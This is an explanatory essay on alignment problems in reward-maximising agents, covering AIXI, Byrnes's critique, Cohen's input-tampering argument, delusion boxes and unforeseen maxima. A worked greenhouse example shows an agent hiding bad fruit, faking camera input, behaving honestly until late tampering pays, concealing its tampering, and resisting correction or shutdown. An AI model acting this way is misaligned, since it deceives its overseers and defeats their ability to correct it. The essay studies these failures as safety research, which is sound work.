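*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Silver's former employer, discusses what might follow human-level AI. It describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, and covers four routes to it: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI.

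The new kinds of algorithm that Genewein and colleagues discuss include explicit world models and systems that learn from reward, instead of human text, from the start of training. They consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict. But they observe that the later stages of training today's models, which often consist of reinforcement learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have begun to use as much computation as the initial training on text, or more. They expect high-quality text to run out later this decade and think that data from agents' own interactions could replace it. The industry could therefore reach something close to Silver and Sutton's agent through a series of small changes to language models.

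The theoretical reference point for these systems is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward maximiser that combines a universal predictor with planning. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large model trained on text might serve as a rough version of the predictor, with planning added on top. Such a system would get its knowledge from human data but still choose its actions to maximise reward.

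The report identifies evaluation as a likely obstacle. AI that improves itself may stall or degenerate unless the feedback on its work improves just as fast, and nobody knows how to achieve that. Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the report, describes another possible obstacle, an "abstraction barrier". Today's systems mostly recombine concepts that people have worked out, and a model trained only on science from before Newton would be unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Finding new concepts may require experiments in the physical world, which take time. Silver and Sutton would agree about the experiments, and regard learning from experience as the way past the barrier.

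### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning, but thinks they have no workable plan for what it should maximise. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes asks what code someone should write for the reward, and then works out how an extremely capable agent could maximise it:

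- A fitness reward based on step counts pays out if the agent straps the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Forcing the user to exercise under threat would work too.
- A reward for Spanish exam results pays out if the agent bribes the examiner. Over five years, it might also pay to steal money around the world in case the lessons need it.
- A reward for positive feedback pays out if the agent forces or manipulates the user into giving it.

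Byrnes expects the two-level scheme to fail for the same reason. If every possible weighting of the signals gives a reward that is dangerous to maximise, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". He had already made a similar argument in a reply to LeCun, where he wrote that a cost that falls when nearby people seem happy requires some detector of happiness, and that there may be easier ways to set off the detector than to make anyone happy.

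By July 2026 Byrnes had sorted the rewards people suggest to him into three common groups. Some would clearly be disastrous if a system maximised them ruthlessly, such as how often a supervisor presses an "approve" button. Others, such as "flourishing" or "cooperation", are too vague to turn into code. The rest rely on a learned judge, and a strong optimiser would look for whatever that judge wrongly scores highly. Byrnes recommends thinking about rewards with the words "ruthlessly maximise", because "ruthlessly maximise the supervisor's approvals" makes people think of kidnapping as well as the helpful behaviour suggested by "the reward rises when the supervisor approves".

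Leaving out human data matters to this argument because imitation teaches a system to behave as people do. When a language model learns what a polite person would write next, it also learns to write politely. A reinforcement learning agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns only that queuing leads to ice cream. It learns that people follow norms, but it has no reason to follow them itself unless doing so earns reward. Most humans do have such reasons, and Byrnes thinks human brains also learn from reward. He concludes that a safe reward probably exists, but that nobody yet understands the part of the brain's reward system that makes people care about each other.

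Even if the reward is right, an agent may misjudge a new plan. The reward arrives only after the agent has acted, so it usually judges the plan by its learned value function, which may be wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has experienced. If the plan is for the agent to copy itself to another computer, correcting the estimate afterwards is too late.

These examples establish less than the title of Byrnes's post might suggest. They show only that every reward proposed so far fails in some thought experiment. The worst examples also assume an agent powerful enough to threaten users or rob banks, but the paint shaker example requires only a robot arm, and the reward fails just as completely.

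### The designers' answers

Silver and Sutton's chapter, published before Byrnes's criticism, already addresses much of it. They argue that the reward can draw on many grounded signals, that feedback can correct a bad reward by trial and error, and that an agent can notice people's distress and adapt. For example, people could change the reward of a system making paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the targets they set each other after somebody games one, and concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

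Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by changing the reward when they see an agent do something silly, then training again. He expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. A commenter on his post suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, which would reduce the danger. Byrnes replied that developers could keep fixing the failures they see without learning how to prevent the ones an agent hides.

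Both sides can use the greenhouse example for calculations. Suppose the two-level scheme can use the noon camera and a packing scale that weighs picked fruit. Every evening the owners rate the system from 0 to 10. The table gives invented weekly results for three strategies.

| Strategy | Camera count | Weight on scale | Sound fruit | Owners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ripe fruit hanging | 400 | 20 kg | 20 kg | 3 |
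| Pick fruit when it is ripe | 100 | 60 kg | 60 kg | 8 |
| Pick late and hide soft fruit at the bottom of the crates | 200 | 70 kg | 40 kg | 9 |

At first the agent is rewarded only for tomatoes in the camera's picture, so it leaves the fruit hanging. The owners find soft tomatoes and rate it 3, so the upper level increases the reward for each kilogram on the scale. If a tomato in the picture is worth one point, picking ripe fruit earns more than leaving it once a kilogram is worth more than 7.5 points. The upper level raises the reward above that threshold, and the rating rises to 8. Silver and Sutton's method has corrected a bad reward without anyone rewriting the code.

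A more capable agent then discovers the third strategy, which scores higher than honest picking on both the camera and the scale. No choice of positive weights can therefore give honest picking the higher total. Replacing the weights with a neural network would not help either if its output always rose with both signals. This is a small version of Byrnes's snake pit. The upper level doesn't search for an alternative, because the owners see heavy crates with good fruit on top and give a 9.

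More signals can help, but only if the honest strategy does better on at least one of them. Suppose customers return the 30 kg of soft fruit. If the scale is worth one point per kilogram and the camera nothing, a penalty of more than a third of a point per returned kilogram makes honest picking the best of the three strategies again. A reviewer can test any design that combines signals by checking that each bad strategy on the list does worse than the intended one on at least one signal, though this can't cover strategies that nobody has listed.

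Correcting the agent also reduces the reward it can earn. While the camera is the only source of reward, the agent earns 400 points a week. If a complaint led to the reward being based entirely on the scale, at one point per kilogram, the agent could earn at most 70 points a week. With ten weeks left, avoiding the complaint is worth at least 3,300 points. An agent that accounts for future changes to its reward would therefore prefer plans in which the owners never find the soft fruit. The designers could rescale the new reward so that the agent loses nothing, but if they set it too high, the agent would gain by provoking complaints.

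Silver and Sutton point out that real experience takes time, which slows progress and could give people longer to react. An agent growing tomatoes, for example, has to wait for them to ripen. But it could learn in a thousand greenhouses at once, or in a simulator, and hiding soft fruit to increase its reward would take only an afternoon.

### When satisfaction becomes the reward

In the footnote's reading of the scheme, the owners' rating is the agent's overall reward. Hiding the soft fruit earns 9 and honest picking earns 8, so the agent prefers to hide it. Before, the deception was a side effect of maximising the weight on the scale, and a better set of signals could have removed it. Now it directly raises the reward, as does anything else that puts the owners in a good mood when they rate the agent, such as warming the greenhouse before they come in. If the arm can reach the tablet on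 which they enter the rating, the agent can press 10 every evening and grow nothing, which would be reward tampering.

The rating also stops being useful as evidence. While the agent was maximising weight on the scale, a high rating was a partly independent sign that things were going well. Once the agent chooses actions for their effect on the rating, the owners can't tell from a high rating whether the harvest was good or a trick succeeded.

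Keeping satisfaction at the upper level limits this problem but does not remove it. The upper level still keeps whichever weights produce the highest ratings, and in the table those weights lead to hidden fruit. But it applies little optimisation pressure, because it gets only one rating an evening, about 140 in a season. An agent that maximises the rating directly can apply much more. Silver and Sutton's world model would predict future conversations with the user, so it could presumably predict ratings as well. The agent could then compare ten million plans for the week by how much the owners would like them.

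The chapter's cake example suggests that the owners could rate the system better by waiting until customers have eaten the tomatoes. Hiding soft fruit might then earn a 2 while honest picking still earned an 8. The owners would also have to keep the tablet away from the arm. With one rating a month, the agent would get about five in a season instead of 140, and it would have to work out which of several weeks' actions had earned each one.

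## Working out what a perfect reward maximiser would do

Nobody can list everything a capable agent might do for reward, but designers can work out what an agent that made no mistakes would do with the same reward and actions. If that agent would serve them badly, better learning and more search will not fix the design. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined such an agent, AIXI, with a single equation in 2000.

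### The AIXI equation

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, and it carries on until a final step m. In the form that Hutter discusses in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), its action at step k is

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The curly brackets name what each operation runs over, and "arg max" means the action that gives the largest result. The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

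- Each q is a computer program that stands for a possible world. For any imagined future, the last sum includes the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then go on to produce that future.
- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents this as an extension of Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction to agents that act.
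- The sum in round brackets is all the reward from now until the end. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives a version with a discount factor.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. AIXI averages over what it might observe after each action, and for each possible observation it works out the best next action.

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average across all the worlds a computer could simulate, when simpler worlds count for more. Other agents can still beat it in particular worlds. AIXI also needs no separate instruction to explore. Because it plans its response to every possible observation, it runs an experiment whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up by experimenting.

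No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many possible worlds, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains. It would also need to know whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print something, and no general method can determine this. Programmers can approximate AIXI, and the approximations improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

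AIXI has been compared to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. AIXI sets an upper limit on what any agent can achieve, and people can use it to derive the consequences of strong optimisation without guessing how engineers will build the optimiser. A conclusion about AIXI applies to a real system only if that system shares the properties the argument relies on, so a reviewer has to check each assumption separately.

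AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, for example as a program on a machine that someone could switch off, because its definition includes only computable worlds and AIXI is not computable. Arguments about agents protecting themselves therefore need a modified version of AIXI.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne applied this kind of reasoning in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), the paper behind the box-and-camera example in The Conversation. The greenhouse agent's past rewards likewise fit two hypotheses. The *bench hypothesis* is that its reward is the number of ripe tomatoes on the bench. The *picture hypothesis* is that its reward is the number in the noon picture. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. More data of the same kind cannot show which is true. The picture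 hypothesis is true, because the counting software receives only the picture.

Cohen goes through the six assumptions of the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays of each game guessing what earns points and checking its guesses.
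2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. The agent has no overwhelming initial bias towards the bench hypothesis. Chess programs probably do have such a bias, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a story about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers can include the camera in its explanation at little extra cost.
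4. Testing the hypotheses costs little compared with the reward at stake.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some plan probably exists that would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. If people try to prevent this and the agent can win, a sufficiently advanced agent probably will.

Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent will put something in front of the lens at noon to see which number its reward follows. The reward will follow the picture, and from then on the bench will matter to the agent only as a way of filling the picture.

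One interviewer suggested blocking the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer picture hypothesis, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "does not count" button. Enough of these complications might make the agent ignore the picture hypothesis, and he would like researchers to test this.

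*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that doesn't need a test. If it understands reinforcement learning and the computer it runs on, it can work out that every past success ended with a high number in a certain memory location. The paper calls tampering the uniquely correct way for such an agent to generalise from its training. The data alone don't justify that claim, because they fit both hypotheses, but a greenhouse agent that had read the camera's manual could be almost sure of the picture hypothesis on its first day.

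### When a test pays

The greenhouse example shows how likely the picture hypothesis has to be before a test is worthwhile. We can rescale the reward so that the agent can earn at most 1 a day, and assume that honest growing earns 0.8. The arm can instead hold a photograph of a packed bench in front of the lens. This earns 1 if the picture hypothesis is true. If the bench hypothesis is true, we assume that a day without a real picture earns 0.

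Let p be the probability the agent gives to the picture hypothesis and N the number of days left, including today. The agent could test for one day and then do whatever works better. With probability p it earns 1 every day, or N in total. With probability 1 − p it earns nothing today and 0.8 on each of the other N − 1 days. Honest growing throughout earns 0.8N, so the test pays if

pN + (1 − p) × 0.8(N − 1) > 0.8N

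Collecting the terms in p gives

p(0.2N + 0.8) > 0.8

p > 4 / (N + 4)

| Days left | Test pays if p is above | Extra bits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | −2 |
| 10 | 29% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.8% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 11.3 |

The threshold falls because a failed test loses the agent one day's honest reward however long the season is, while a successful one gains it 0.2 for every remaining day. With 100 days left and p at 10%, the test will probably fail, but the agent still runs it because its expected total is 81.3 with the test and 80 without.

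An agent's planning horizon matters as much as its beliefs. Two agents with the same world model and the same 10% suspicion about the camera will behave differently if one plans for a week and the other for a season, which is why some designers propose short horizons. Discounting future reward has the same effect as shortening the horizon. In a season that never ends, a discount factor of 0.99 gives exactly the same threshold as a 100-day season, and a factor of 0.9 gives the same threshold as a 10-day season.

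The last column connects the test to AIXI, supposing that each hypothesis is a single program. With 100 days left, the test is worthwhile even if the picture program is up to 4.6 bits longer than the bench program, and each doubling of the horizon allows one more bit. If a designer made the picture program 30 bits longer, the test would be worthwhile only with billions of days left. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and AIXI's definition leaves the choice of language open. A five-bit difference is enough to decide whether the agent interferes with the camera here, although theorists often treat the choice of language as unimportant because it changes lengths by at most a constant.

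The result also depends on how far the reward for honest work falls below the maximum. If honest growing earned 0.99 a day, p would have to exceed about 50% with 100 days left. Designers can therefore weaken the incentive by letting good work earn nearly the maximum, although with 10,000 days left the threshold falls to 1% again.

An accident can also give the agent the evidence it would get from an experiment. If a visitor in a red spotted shirt walks past the lens and the count jumps, the agent has seen that the picture may not match the bench, without giving up any reward. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the sensor has ever failed in a way that raised the reward, as well as whether the agent would choose to interfere with it.

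### What the risk of discovery does

Now suppose the agent is sure of the picture hypothesis, but each day it holds up the photograph there is a 1% chance that the owners notice before noon and switch it off for good. Over 100 days, constant tampering would earn about 63 and honest growing would earn 80, so even this small daily risk is enough to deter constant tampering.

The risk of losing later reward is not enough to keep the agent honest until the end. On any given day, tampering gains 0.19 (a 99% chance of earning 1, minus the 0.8 from honest work) and puts 1% of all later reward at risk. The gain outweighs the risk once the agent expects less than 19 from the remaining days. The best plan is to grow tomatoes honestly for 78 days and hold up the photograph for the last 22, which earns about 82. The owners could not predict the tampering from the records of the first 78 days.

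This agent would also gain a great deal by lowering the risk of discovery. If it could cut the risk to 0.1% a day, perhaps by holding up the photograph only when the camera takes its picture, tampering all season would earn about 95. Concealment is therefore useful to the agent, even though nobody rewarded it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the same argument about a much more powerful system, which would behave well until it had a workable plan for taking control. The paper compares this system to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish until it is strong enough to take the fish from the trainer's hands.

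### Securing the signal

Assumptions 5 and 6 extend the argument to a catastrophe. An agent that has settled on the picture hypothesis would try to keep the camera registering the maximum for as long as possible. According to Hear This Idea, Cohen thinks setting its own reward to the maximum in memory would not be enough, because people would shut the agent down the next day. It would also have to stop them from ever doing so. After that, it could still reduce smaller risks, such as a comet strike. If more energy could raise the probability of keeping its reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, a maximiser would use that energy.

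Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation that people would end up competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy needed to grow food. If the agent won, people would have none left.

Using other AI systems as guards would not obviously help. Cohen argues that guards weaker than the agent would not affect the outcome, and that guards strong enough to matter would have the same incentive to secure their own rewards. The agent could offer to maximise the guards' rewards too if they let it proceed. The argument applies only to guards that are also long-term reward maximisers.

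The greenhouse agent fails assumption 5 because it cannot take control of much with a heater, a hose and one mechanical arm. A reviewer concerned only with catastrophe could stop there. Cohen doubts that his argument has much bearing on moderately capable agents, because people would switch off an agent that did anything that looked bad. But they would have to notice first. The greenhouse agent could spoil a harvest with a photograph, without any control over the world, if its owners didn't look at the camera at noon.

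### Instrumental convergence

Seeking energy and avoiding shutdown are examples of *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that a few such goals help with almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The goals usually listed include staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and gaining resources or knowledge.

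Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many environments, the best policy for a randomly chosen reward tends to keep options open. Suppose, for example, that an agent's choices can lead to ten final outcomes, nine of which require it to stay switched on. If each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is the best choice nine times out of ten.

Designers do not choose rewards at random, and useful goals do not always compel an agent to act. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

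- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the leading arguments do not show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, and that even showing they would pursue power in ordinary ways is harder than showing that power would be useful to them. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

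The bank example exposes a gap in arguments about intelligent agents in general. It is a weaker objection to the argument about a perfect reward maximiser, which by definition values only reward. Such an agent could understand why the owners would object to the photograph and still ignore their objection unless it affected the count. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that a model can recognise the right answer, but a system that pursued only reward would also have good reason to give that answer.

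Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly supports the idea. He models an agent whose goals are unknown and proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions of power. But he also proves that none of these definitions can rank every pair of options. For example, without knowing the greenhouse agent's reward, nobody could say whether a longer arm or a larger heating budget would give it more power. Tarsney finds the idea more useful for predicting agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome can bring about the one it prefers, whatever that is. Instrumental convergence is therefore more informative about the kind of agent that assumption 5 describes than about limited systems like those now in use.

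### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), modified AIXI to study tampering directly. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change any incoming observation, including the reward, before it arrives. They then asked what four ideal agents would do with it:

| What the agent seeks | Does it keep using the box? |
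|---|---|
| Reward | Yes, to set its reward to 1 at every step |
| A fixed goal, judged by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge of the world | No, because the box can teach it little |

The reward-seeking agent starts using the box, at the latest, once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 / (2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without using it. If r is 0.8, this threshold is 83%, close to the 80% for one day in the greenhouse. Both figures are high because both calculations assume the agent can't try the trick and go back to honest work if it fails. Ring and Orseau's threshold is slightly higher because it allows for a world without a box in which honest work earns the full reward.

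Ring and Orseau point out that an agent with a box like this can still reason and receive information from the world, so it need not become harmless like a person lost in a drug. They then made the agent mortal by storing its program inside the world, where other things could alter or delete it. This also fills the gap in AIXI's definition. In the special case they analysed, the perfect reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because the box gives it a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its program survives.

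### Finding the incentive on a diagram

A reviewer can look for an incentive to tamper before anyone builds the system. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with *causal influence diagrams*, which connect an agent's decisions to its rewards with arrows for cause and effect. The greenhouse has two such paths:

- arm and heating → tomatoes on the bench → picture → count
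- arm → photograph in front of the lens → picture → count

The owners want the agent to use only the path through the bench. Something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path from a decision to a reward, so if every arrow from the agent's actions to the camera were removed, the agent would have no reason to interfere with the camera. An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists.

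Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the counting software, from tampering with its input, such as holding up the photograph. They illustrate tampering with the function using a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives reward for rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and standing on certain squares lets the agent change what each object is worth. An ideal standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects them all.

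Their remedy changes one symbol in what the agent maximises. A standard agent judges each future state by the reward function that will be in force then:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The redesigned agent, planning at time k, judges every future state by the reward function it has now:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here S is the state of the world and Θ is the setting of the reward function. Rewriting the counting software no longer helps, because the current software would not score that plan higher. But if the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction. On the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. A version that ignores how corrections would affect its later behaviour neither seeks nor avoids them, so it passes the user and then collects diamonds. This version behaves well because it leaves a true fact about its future out of its planning, and a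 designer would have to make sure it kept doing so as it became more capable.

This would not stop the agent from using the photograph, which deceives the current software as well as it would deceive any later version. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less reason to corrupt an input that it also needs for its own decisions. The greenhouse agent would lose little by covering the lens, because it has separate sensors for temperature and moisture and needs to cover the lens only for a moment.

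### Can an agent value the world instead?

Bill Hibbard proposed removing the incentive for input tampering by making an agent's reward depend on its model of the world and not directly on its observations. The greenhouse agent would then earn reward for the number of ripe tomatoes it believes are on the bench. Holding up a photograph would not change that belief, because the agent would know it was a photograph.

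This needs an accurate world model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever their values are. It is harder to ensure that the reward function can interpret the model, because a learned model may store "twelve ripe tomatoes" in a form that nobody can read, like MuZero's hidden states. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could then look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets as success, so the agent would exploit errors in how its beliefs are interpreted instead of errors in what the camera shows.

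If the interpreter works perfectly, the greenhouse agent now actually aims to have ripe tomatoes on the bench. It still leaves them hanging for four days, because the owners wanted a harvest but specified a count. It also has a reason to resist correction, since an agent with a better goal would leave fewer tomatoes on the bench. Everitt and colleagues state that their designs do not solve the problem of choosing a good reward.

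### How far real systems fit the argument

Real learning systems are not AIXI, and a trained network need not have any hypothesis about where its reward comes from. However, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from its behaviour. Better performance requires a more accurate model. This makes assumption 1 more plausible for capable agents, but a network could model the camera perfectly without having a high count as its goal. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks have that goal.

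Another objection is that resources have diminishing value. Once the camera is 99.9% safe, more energy can add at most a tenth of a percentage point of safety. Diminishing value alone would not stop a perfect maximiser, because it takes any gain it can get without losing reward elsewhere. Cohen says that people intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent.

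Gaining resources can also put reward at risk. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the greenhouse agent loses its signal for good. Taking over the neighbour's power supply would halve that chance, but it carries a 1% chance that somebody notices and switches the agent off. The plan would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk and add a full point, so a perfect maximiser would not take the power unless the chance of discovery fell below 0.05%.

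## Looking for high-reward strategies nobody imagined

The greenhouse agent calculations so far compared strategies that somebody had already thought of, such as holding a photograph in front of the camera. A system that searches millions of plans will also score plans that nobody has listed. Designers can look for those plans before they build the system.

### Two sets of options

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *unforeseen maximum* for an option that scores higher on the reward than any the designers considered, but badly on the intended goal. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained problems in AI safety, defines the term using two sets of policies. The designers consider the policies in a set N, while the machine searches a larger set M that contains all of N. U is the reward, V measures how well a result serves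 the intended goal, and E[U | π] is the average reward expected from policy π.

- The designers' favourite is π₁ = arg max{π in N} E[U | π].
- The machine's favourite is π₀ = arg max{π in M} E[U | π].
- π₀ is an unforeseen maximum if E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] and E[V | π₀] is far below E[V | π₁].

The designers can judge every policy in N correctly and still mispredict what the machine will do. Adding options never lowers the highest reward available, because π₁ is still available, but it can lower V without limit. The condition on V also separates bad surprises from good ones such as AlphaGo's move 37.

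Yudkowsky's example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a director of the AI institute IDSIA, proposed rewarding an AI for compression progress, which is its improvement at compressing what it observes. Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which a computer can rebuild the original. A law of physics does this for a table of measurements, so Schmidhuber expected the reward to produce science, and art too. During the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts a long run of identical digits, shows the AI the result and then reveals the key.

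Suppose the AI earns one point for each bit of storage it saves. A new scientific law that halves the space needed for a million bits of measurements would earn 500,000 points. Now suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the stream looks like random noise, and the AI has to store all of it. With the key, the AI can store "a million zeros, encrypted with this key" instead, which takes less than a thousand bits and earns more than 999,000 points. The device has to pick the key itself, because an AI that already knew the key would have no progress left to make. The trick would teach nobody anything, but repeating it once a second for a day would earn as much as about 170,000 such laws.

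### Why the best-scoring option tends to be strange

An unforeseen maximum is usually more extreme than the result the designers had in mind. *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI the goal of making people smile, learned from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the way to get the most smiles would be to fill all the space within reach with microscopic smiling faces. The reward depends on the number of faces, not their size, and more faces fit if each one is smaller.

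The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features left out to extreme values. In the greenhouse, suppose the plants on the bench can carry 6 kg of ripe fruit at a time, and the counting software ignores anything lighter than 10 g. If each tomato weighs w grams, the most the camera can count is

count = 6,000 / w

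Six kilograms of fruit gives a count of 60 if the tomatoes are an ordinary 100 g each, and 600 if they are 10 g each. To maximise the count, an agent that could control fruit size would grow the smallest tomatoes the software still counts.

This happens only when sacrificing the missing feature increases the reward. The reward also leaves out the colour of the greenhouse door, but repainting the door would not produce more tomatoes, so the agent has no reason to do it. Designers can therefore narrow their search by listing everything they care about that the reward omits and checking whether sacrificing each item would increase the reward.

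Ruling out one extreme option often leads to another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the computer scientist Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps the best-scoring designs and makes altered copies of them. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

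### Why people overlook options they would dislike

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests several reasons why intelligent people propose rewards like Schmidhuber's. One is that people search mainly for options they would be willing to take. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, never thinks of dynamite. The article acknowledges that chess players regularly find moves they would hate their opponent to make, but it argues that this takes a deliberate effort to adopt the opponent's point of view, which people may not make for a machine they like. People can also imagine an opponent who wants to beat them more easily than one that wants tiny smiling faces, because nobody has ever faced the second kind.

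People also miss strange options because these break rules of thumb that normally hold. Most problems don't have microscopic solutions, so people don't look for any. A simpler mistake is to stop looking after showing that good behaviour raises the reward. Making people happy produces smiles, but a maximiser will choose it only if nothing else produces more.

People may also resist an unwelcome option after somebody points it out. Arbital compares this to an employee who asks for a raise by arguing that it will help the project. Somebody who wants an AI to do science has a motive to argue that science is the best way to maximise the reward, and will tend to look for faults in any alternative. Designers can check for this bias by noticing whether they dislike every alternative as soon as they hear it.

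These explanations are plausible, but Arbital supports them with anecdotes rather than experiments. Lehman and colleagues provide some evidence that experts fail to rule out absurd options. One evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Another algorithm, meant to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists had not ruled out because no physicist would have proposed it.

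### Two meanings of "beyond imagination"

The claim that a system could do things people cannot imagine has a weaker and a stronger meaning. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls a system *cognitively uncontainable* when people can't think of all the strategies it might use. In the weaker sense, people don't think of a strategy but would see at once why it works if somebody described it. The photograph in front of the lens is an example.

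In the stronger sense, people would not expect the strategy to work even if they saw the plan. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Running river water over the walls would make sense to that person, but a drawing of an air conditioner would not, because it relies on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody knew then.

Whether a strategy is of the stronger kind depends on who evaluates it. Ripe tomatoes give off ethylene, a gas that makes other tomatoes ripen. Owners who didn't know this would expect leaving overripe fruit among green fruit to lower the count, but a plant scientist would expect it to raise the count. Showing a plan to more kinds of expert can therefore move some strategies from the stronger kind to the weaker kind, but not strategies that rely on facts no expert knows.

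In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) quotes Arbital's arguments for and against the stronger kind. One argument for it is that some subjects are rich and only partly understood. Human psychology is an example, and new ways of influencing it have often surprised people. Another argument is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century methods, although their brains were much like ours. It would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing important left to learn.

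One argument against the existence of strategies beyond human imagination is that people understand some subjects very well. Chemists, for example, can be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with an ordinary chemical reaction. A weaker argument is that we see no sign of alien civilisations. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, aliens could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be harder to explain.

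The argument from known physics works well for ruling out results, but much less well for ruling out strategies. No plan can make the lamps deliver more energy than they draw. But the greenhouse's counting software has millions of learned numbers, and physics gives no practical way to find every picture it miscounts. The software might count a grey speckled pattern as 500 tomatoes, and an owner looking at the pattern would have no reason to expect that. Knowing physics well therefore gives little protection when the grader itself is poorly understood.

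A physical limit on genuine results can still expose some tricks. The bench holds at most 6 kg of ripe fruit and the software ignores anything under 10 g, so no picture of the real plants can produce a count above 600. If the software reports 900, the owners know that something is wrong even if they can't imagine how the agent did it. A false count of 500 would pass this check.

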